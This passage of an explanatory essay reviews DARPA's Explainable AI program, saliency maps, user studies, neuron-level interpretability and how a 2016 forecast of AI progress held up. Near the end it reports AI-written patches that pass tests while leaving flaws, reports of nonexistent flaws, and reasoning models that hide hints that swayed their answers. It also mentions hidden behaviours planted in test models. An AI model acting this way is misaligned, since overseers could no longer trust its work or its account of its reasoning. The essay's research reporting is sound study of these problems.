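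RISE's developers deliberately did not judge its maps by whether they looked right to people. A classifier may recognize cows by the grass around them, and a map that highlights the grass is then correct, however odd it looks. Not everyone followed this warning. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey that still presents RISE as a useful method, praises its smooth maps for being "more consistent with human explanation."

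### What the user studies found

Deletion tests involve no users, so they could not show whether explanations helped people, which was DARPA's main question. Gunning and Aha wrote that the program had to judge explanations by how much they helped people, and they described four experimental conditions. Some participants used the explainable system with its explanations, some used it without them, some saw only partial explanations, and some used a leading system that could not provide explanations. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparison with the last group shows whether making a model explainable has made it perform worse.

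The evaluators measured users' satisfaction, task performance, trust and "mental models", or ideas of how the system works. One way to test a mental model is to ask users to predict what the system will do next. Asking whether they understand the system is less reliable because, as *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) points out, people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems.

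The teams' studies had about 12,700 participants, according to the program's 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Eric Vorm, Jennifer Wang and Matt Turek. Most took part online without supervision. Participants generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to be useful and the explanation did not take too much effort to absorb. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. Berkeley's team found that letting users give the system advice raised their trust in it significantly more than explanations alone did.

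Explanations had mixed results in an experiment at Oregon State University. The team asked 124 people to watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, the kind of explanation RISE produces, some saw bars showing which rewards the agent expected from each move, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. They also found the work much more taxing, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next move worse than everyone else.

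The same university had more success when it changed how people used the explanations. It adapted the military's after-action review, in which soldiers go over what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. Participants who followed this routine found more of the AI's reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms than those given only the explanations.

DARPA had wanted a computer model that could predict how good an explanation would be. According to the retrospective, the psychologists produced only descriptive models, and no kind of explanation suited every user. Charles River's researchers concluded that many game-playing agents with high scores were too brittle to explain well. They also found that people invented wildly wrong theories of how an AI worked and were reluctant to give them up.

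The program helped some people understand some AI systems, mostly on difficult tasks and with explanations designed for the purpose. The methods are harder to compare. The original plan was to test every team's system on common problems set by the evaluator, but by 2019 Gunning and Aha described problems that the developers and the evaluator had selected together. A team might therefore have done well because its explanations were better or because the task suited its system.

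### Is the explanation true?

A user can find an explanation helpful even if it misdescribes the model. The computer scientist Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this danger is inherent in adding explanations after a model is built. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it doesn't match perfectly, it is wrong some of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

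Her main example is predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the available data, but doesn't use race itself. A second model could imitate the first quite accurately with a rule based on race. The second model would then explain the predictions in terms of race, which the first model never used.

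Saliency maps can look almost the same for right and wrong labels, as Rudin shows with a picture of a dog and its maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which makes both the explanation and the model look better than they are.

Rudin's alternative is to use models simple enough to understand from the start. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, is just as accurate. Simplicity also reduces clerical mistakes. If people make an error in 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

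She also criticized DARPA's chart because it was not based on data and its axes had no units. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let her team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

The criticism of the chart is fair, though Gunning's slides labeled the explainability axis "notional". The retrospective moved somewhat toward Rudin's position, reporting that training a system to explain itself sometimes improved its performance. DARPA's call for proposals had also recommended simple models as one of the three strategies, and it cited Bayesian rule lists, a method Rudin had helped develop.

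Her case is strongest for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns, such as age. She concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is much harder even to define. Much of XAI's testing involved images and video. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argues that separate explanations are practical because they can be applied to whichever technique currently performs best, although they inherently differ from how the system works. Prabhakar made a related point in 2023, when she compared AI with medicines that doctors use without fully knowing how they work.

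RISE avoids part of the objection because it queries the original model instead of training an imitation, and deleting the highlighted pixels tests whether they affect the answer. In the sheep photograph, its map for "cow" also highlighted a particular animal. But RISE cannot show what the model does with those pixels, which may be what a user most needs to know when deciding about bail or a military target.

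Later critics have found similar faults in the field XAI helped to popularize. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that widely used tools do not clearly distinguish correlation from causation, and can highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the predicted outcome. Researchers also seldom test their explanations on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed more than 18,000 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that fewer than 1 percent reported a study with human participants. Not all of those papers promised to help human users, but by this measure DARPA was unusual in insisting on user studies.

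### The return to individual neurons

Much recent work tries to find out what a network computes internally, which would address the complaint about faithfulness more directly. MIT's labeling of single neurons under XAI was an early attempt. Researchers later became discouraged because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a famous one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the leading theory, superposition, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a "sparse autoencoder", to separate the concepts, and studied that model.

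In 2026 several groups argued that sparse autoencoders might be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a language model's computations about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers in the field, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for superposition.

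Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied one open language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Another model, given these descriptions, was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing passages that made a neuron fire from random text. This is a demanding test of whether a description is true, but it relied on a model rather than people, so it doesn't show that an analyst or a soldier could use the description.

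In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fired on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospels, one of which is attributed to John, and in both cases it contributed the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Individual facts still depended on many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

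It is less clear how well this will work on larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed for each word or word fragment to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person trying to follow one prediction in the largest model would have far more neurons to examine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders also don't know whether the findings apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

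The neurons already have some practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the companion study, used selected neurons to detect harmful text. They generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that developers had deliberately hidden in test models. When the study used neurons to examine "unlearning" methods, most of those tested seemed to conceal dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. These tools are for specialists who inspect a model, whereas Gunning had wanted to help the person who has to act on its advice.

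## How have Prabhakar's views and DARPA's 2016 forecast held up?

Prabhakar returned to government in October 2022 as President Biden's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In The Verge's *Biden’s top tech adviser says AI is a ‘today problem’*, an interview recorded in June 2024, she said that AI had "hijacked" most of her first year. She told Margonelli (2023), in *How does this country do big things?*, that one of her office's jobs was to provide "technical ground truth" about what AI can and cannot do. Her 2016 slides had tried to provide this for second-wave AI.

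### Can testing replace explanation?

At a conference in July 2023, Prabhakar compared AI regulation to the brakes on a car, which let a driver go faster. Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023) also reported her view that AI would not reach its full power until people trusted it. She was now talking about trust among the whole public, whereas in 2016 she had worried about whether a commander could trust a computer's advice.

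The next month, the Associated Press asked her how realistic it was to make AI explainable, as the Senate's majority leader wanted. In the interview, which Fortune ran as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be*, she replied that deep-learning systems are "black box in nature". She compared them to a medicine she takes every day without being able to predict exactly how it will interact with her cells. Before clinical trials, sellers could offer powders that might cure or kill a patient. Trials showed which drugs were safe enough to use, and she expected testing to do something similar for AI.

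This is consistent with Explainable AI (XAI), which DARPA had planned under her, because trials and explanations serve different purposes. Suppose tests show that a system's alerts are right 99 percent of the time. An analyst who receives 1,000 alerts can expect about ten false ones, but the tests do not show which ones. XAI was meant to help the analyst find them.

An explanation can mislead, so it has to be tested as well as the model. XAI's user studies resembled drug trials, with the explanation as the treatment.

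The medical analogy is weaker in other respects. A drug's molecule stays the same after the trial, whereas a company may replace an AI model within months, and an attacker can design inputs to defeat it. People also use general-purpose models in ways nobody tested. Prabhakar addressed this last problem in June 2024, when she told Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, that a model has to be trustworthy enough for a specific use. Giving medical advice and inventing new forms of poetry require very different standards.

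She also still wanted to understand the models. In Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024), she called AI "a pretty empirical business" in which trust "does not rest on a solid foundation", and said the government should fund the missing basic research. She had made nearly the same complaint about deep learning's lack of theory in 2016. But her view of what to do in the meantime had changed. In 2016 she recommended choosing applications carefully and hoped for third-wave machines that could explain their decisions. By 2023 she was advising a country that already used opaque models widely.

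### Risks from better AI

Her account of the dangers changed more. In *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023), she told a House subcommittee that many of AI's current safety risks came from its limitations, inaccuracies and misapplication, and gave car crashes and battlefield errors as examples. She had made the same argument in 2016. Better models reduce those risks, but she also described a danger that grows as the technology improves: people would need less knowledge and skill to attack critical infrastructure or develop biological threats.

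Prabhakar's "classic example" in The Verge was cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both want to find flaws quickly and use "the same core capability" to do it. The machines in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge both attacked and defended, but she was speaking about cybersecurity in general, so the connection with the contest is an inference.

She concluded that restricting a powerful model would also deprive defenders and drug designers of it. She also doubted that governments could confine models as they confine nuclear materials, since a model is a collection of numbers that anyone can copy. She preferred to regulate harmful uses, many of which, such as fraud, were already illegal.

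In an interview with Steven Levy of WIRED in 2024, she described AI models as making "startlingly good statistical predictions." This is still DARPA's definition of the second wave, with a good deal more respect for the results. She told The Verge that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, have three sources:

- **Scale.** Developers train larger models on more data with more computing power. She thought this dominated public discussion too much.
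- **New kinds of data.** A model can learn from biological measurements, sensor readings or administrative records about people, and each brings different abilities and dangers.
- **The surrounding system.** People never use a model by itself. The same model is more dangerous in a car or a missile than in a chatbot, because the system acts on its output.

The third source is close to her 2016 advice about choosing applications. A program that mistakes a toothbrush for a baseball bat does little harm if it only writes captions, but it is dangerous if it aims a weapon. In its slides, DARPA had paid much less attention to the first source. It expected the next advance to come from a new kind of AI and did not suggest that much more data and computing might produce it.

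### What she credits to DARPA

Prabhakar reflected most directly on DARPA's AI work at Brookings in July 2024. She said that a decade earlier, machine learning was already "phenomenally valuable" for finding patterns in cyber intrusions and for sorting an Ebola survivor's antibodies to find ones that might work as treatments. But it had seemed "not that good at dealing with speech and translation and text", which she said generative AI had changed. Her memory is slightly harsher than the record, since the 2016 slides listed Apple's assistant Siri among the second wave's successes. DARPA was also funding research in all three areas at the time.

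The same talk shows how much her hopes for AI in medicine had changed. Her 2016 example was Big Mechanism, which built causal models of cancer from published papers. In 2024 she wanted AI to help design and approve new drugs in months instead of decades. She expected this to come from models trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and on clinical data that drug companies keep to themselves. She said it would not come from models that read research papers. She did not mention Big Mechanism, and a causal model could still help explain why a drug works, but she now expected statistical learning to do much of what DARPA had wanted causal models to do.

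In *How Public R&D Powers AI & Breakthrough Innovation with Arati Prabhakar*, an August 2026 podcast from Alchemist Accelerator, Prabhakar said that a DARPA director needs one of the programs in the portfolio to "change the arc of the future." She said the first from her own tenure to do so was the work on mRNA vaccines, which made the Covid vaccines possible. Her example of a result that had already changed the world came from biology, though calling it the first does not rank it above the AI programs.

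She did credit DARPA with a large part in self-driving cars, but noted that the agency held its vehicle races before she became director. When she visited Google's self-driving project in about 2014, everyone she met there had competed in the races. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary sight in her Palo Alto neighborhood, and she told the host that taking 20 years to become mundane "is not actually overnight."

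The host suggested that the technology industry was failing to communicate AI's value to a fearful public. Prabhakar replied that this was not "a marketing problem." She said that people in towns that had lost their factories to automation and foreign competition, and who now heard that AI would take more jobs, were not irrational to doubt that it would help them. She cited a study in which AI raised customer-service workers' productivity by 14 percent. Admitting that she was exaggerating, she guessed that the company's finance chief was delighted and that none of the workers earned more.

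She wanted public money for uses that companies neglect, including faster drug development, better schools and better weather forecasts. In 2024 she estimated federal spending on AI research at $3 billion to $4 billion a year and supported a proposal to raise it to $32 billion. This argument is more about who chooses AI's purposes than what AI can do, and it has become more prominent in her interviews as AI has become more capable.

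### DARPA's search for the third wave

DARPA kept pursuing third-wave AI after Prabhakar left. In September 2018 its director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a campaign to spend more than $2 billion over several years on new and existing programs. The agency wanted machines that could recognize an unfamiliar situation and adapt to it. It also wanted AI that was more reliable, was harder to deceive and needed less data and electricity. A companion program offered teams up to $1 million and 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible.

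Several programs addressed gaps in the second wave. Lifelong Learning Machines, which began in 2017, was meant to produce systems that could learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Machine Common Sense, run at first by XAI's David Gunning, took two approaches to giving machines the knowledge that people rarely state. One group tried to build models that learned about objects, places and other agents as infants do. Another tried to build a system that could answer common-sense questions after reading the web. Companies soon achieved something close to this with large language models.

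In 2022 DARPA launched Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, its clearest attempt to combine the first two waves, as John Launchbury had proposed. "Neuro" refers to neural networks and "symbolic" to explicit rules and logic. For example, a network might recognize a vehicle and a road in a drone's video, while a symbolic component applies the rule that the drone must stay a certain distance from people. Engineers can inspect the rule and sometimes prove that the system will obey it, but that guarantee depends on the network recognizing every person, which they cannot prove.

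### Is reasoning still minimal?

The 2016 slides rated second-wave AI's ability to reason as minimal. The strongest evidence against this rating today comes from mathematics, particularly a problem about two similar calculations.

For a square of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger squares, the two formulas still differ only in their plus and minus signs, but the permanent is much harder to compute. With 30 rows and 30 columns, a standard method finds the determinant in roughly 27,000 steps, while a standard method for the permanent needs tens of billions.

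Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent cannot be computed efficiently, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the square's size. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP. Proving it requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs written by AI, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both releases included versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. The models could not have copied the answer from their training data, because nobody had found one. "Minimal" no longer describes such systems' reasoning, at least in mathematics.

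These models grew out of the second wave. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then give it problems and reward it for correct answers, and it learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps. They don't give it handwritten rules of mathematical strategy. Lean, by contrast, is a first-wave tool.

### Do they grasp context?

Launchbury complained that second-wave systems needed far more examples than a child does. A user can now describe an unfamiliar task to a language model in a sentence, add a couple of examples and often get a usable result at once. The model interprets the request using the rest of the conversation. This is much of what Launchbury seemed to promise with "contextual adaptation."

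The comparison with a child still overstates the machine's ability, because it has usually read trillions of words before it sees those two examples. Most models also adapt only temporarily. The conversation doesn't change the numbers inside the network, so the system loses what it learned unless it saves notes or its developers train it again. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program aimed for more permanent learning.

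Self-driving cars show another way around the problem. In 2016 Prabhakar warned that a car relying on sophisticated image understanding might be dangerously imperfect. The driverless taxis she now sees also use laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, so an error in interpreting a camera image need not cause a crash. Their success is consistent with her warning, because engineers designed them with that risk in mind.

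### Are the errors still inhuman?

Prabhakar's most memorable objection was that machines were wrong in ways no human would be. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues found that reasoning models could still make such errors. Adding irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. A student would hardly change the arithmetic because of such a remark. The models date from early 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's best models fail this way.

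Other recent mistakes look more human because hurried people make them too. Some AI-written patches pass the tests but leave the flaw in place, and some AI-written reports describe flaws that do not exist.

More familiar errors may be no safer. Anyone could see that the baby was holding a toothbrush, but a specialist may need hours to discover that a plausible report is wrong. Armies now need procedures for mistakes that look like competent work as well as for strange ones.

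### Can they explain themselves?

Taken literally, this limit has disappeared, because a language model will explain any answer on request. Whether the explanation is true is another matter.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time.

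Cynthia Rudin described this danger for separate explanations, but the model's own account is more persuasive because it comes in fluent prose from the model itself. Research on individual neurons may eventually provide a way to check such accounts, but for now a soldier or analyst has little besides the model's own account to rely on.

### Did the third wave arrive?

On one reading, the capabilities DARPA forecast did arrive, but through a different method than it expected. The agency expected a new kind of AI built around explanatory models. Companies instead scaled up statistical learning and trained the resulting models further, producing systems that reason, converse and adapt to new tasks. On this reading, DARPA's slides wrongly presented the weaknesses of 2016's models as permanent features of statistical learning.

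On the opposing reading, the third wave required more than ability. Prabhakar wanted machines that could explain themselves and state their limits, and the hint experiment shows that models of 2025 were still far from explaining themselves. Supporters of this reading can also point out that some of the most impressive systems are hybrids. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for a first-wave checker, and the machines in DARPA's 2025 cybersecurity contest combined language models with conventional program analysis, much as Launchbury had predicted.

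The two sides can agree on most of the facts and still disagree because DARPA defined its waves inconsistently. It named the second wave, "statistical learning", after a method and the third, "contextual adaptation", after an ability, so one system can belong to both. If every success counts as third-wave AI, no evidence could show that the second wave had exceeded its limits.

The 2016 forecast's specific claims were wrong about reasoning and largely wrong about context. They have held up much better on reliability and explanation, which mattered most for the military decisions Prabhakar was discussing. Mathematicians do not have to trust a model that proves a theorem, because the proof checker Lean can verify every step, but a commander has no similar tool for checking a target that a model recommends.
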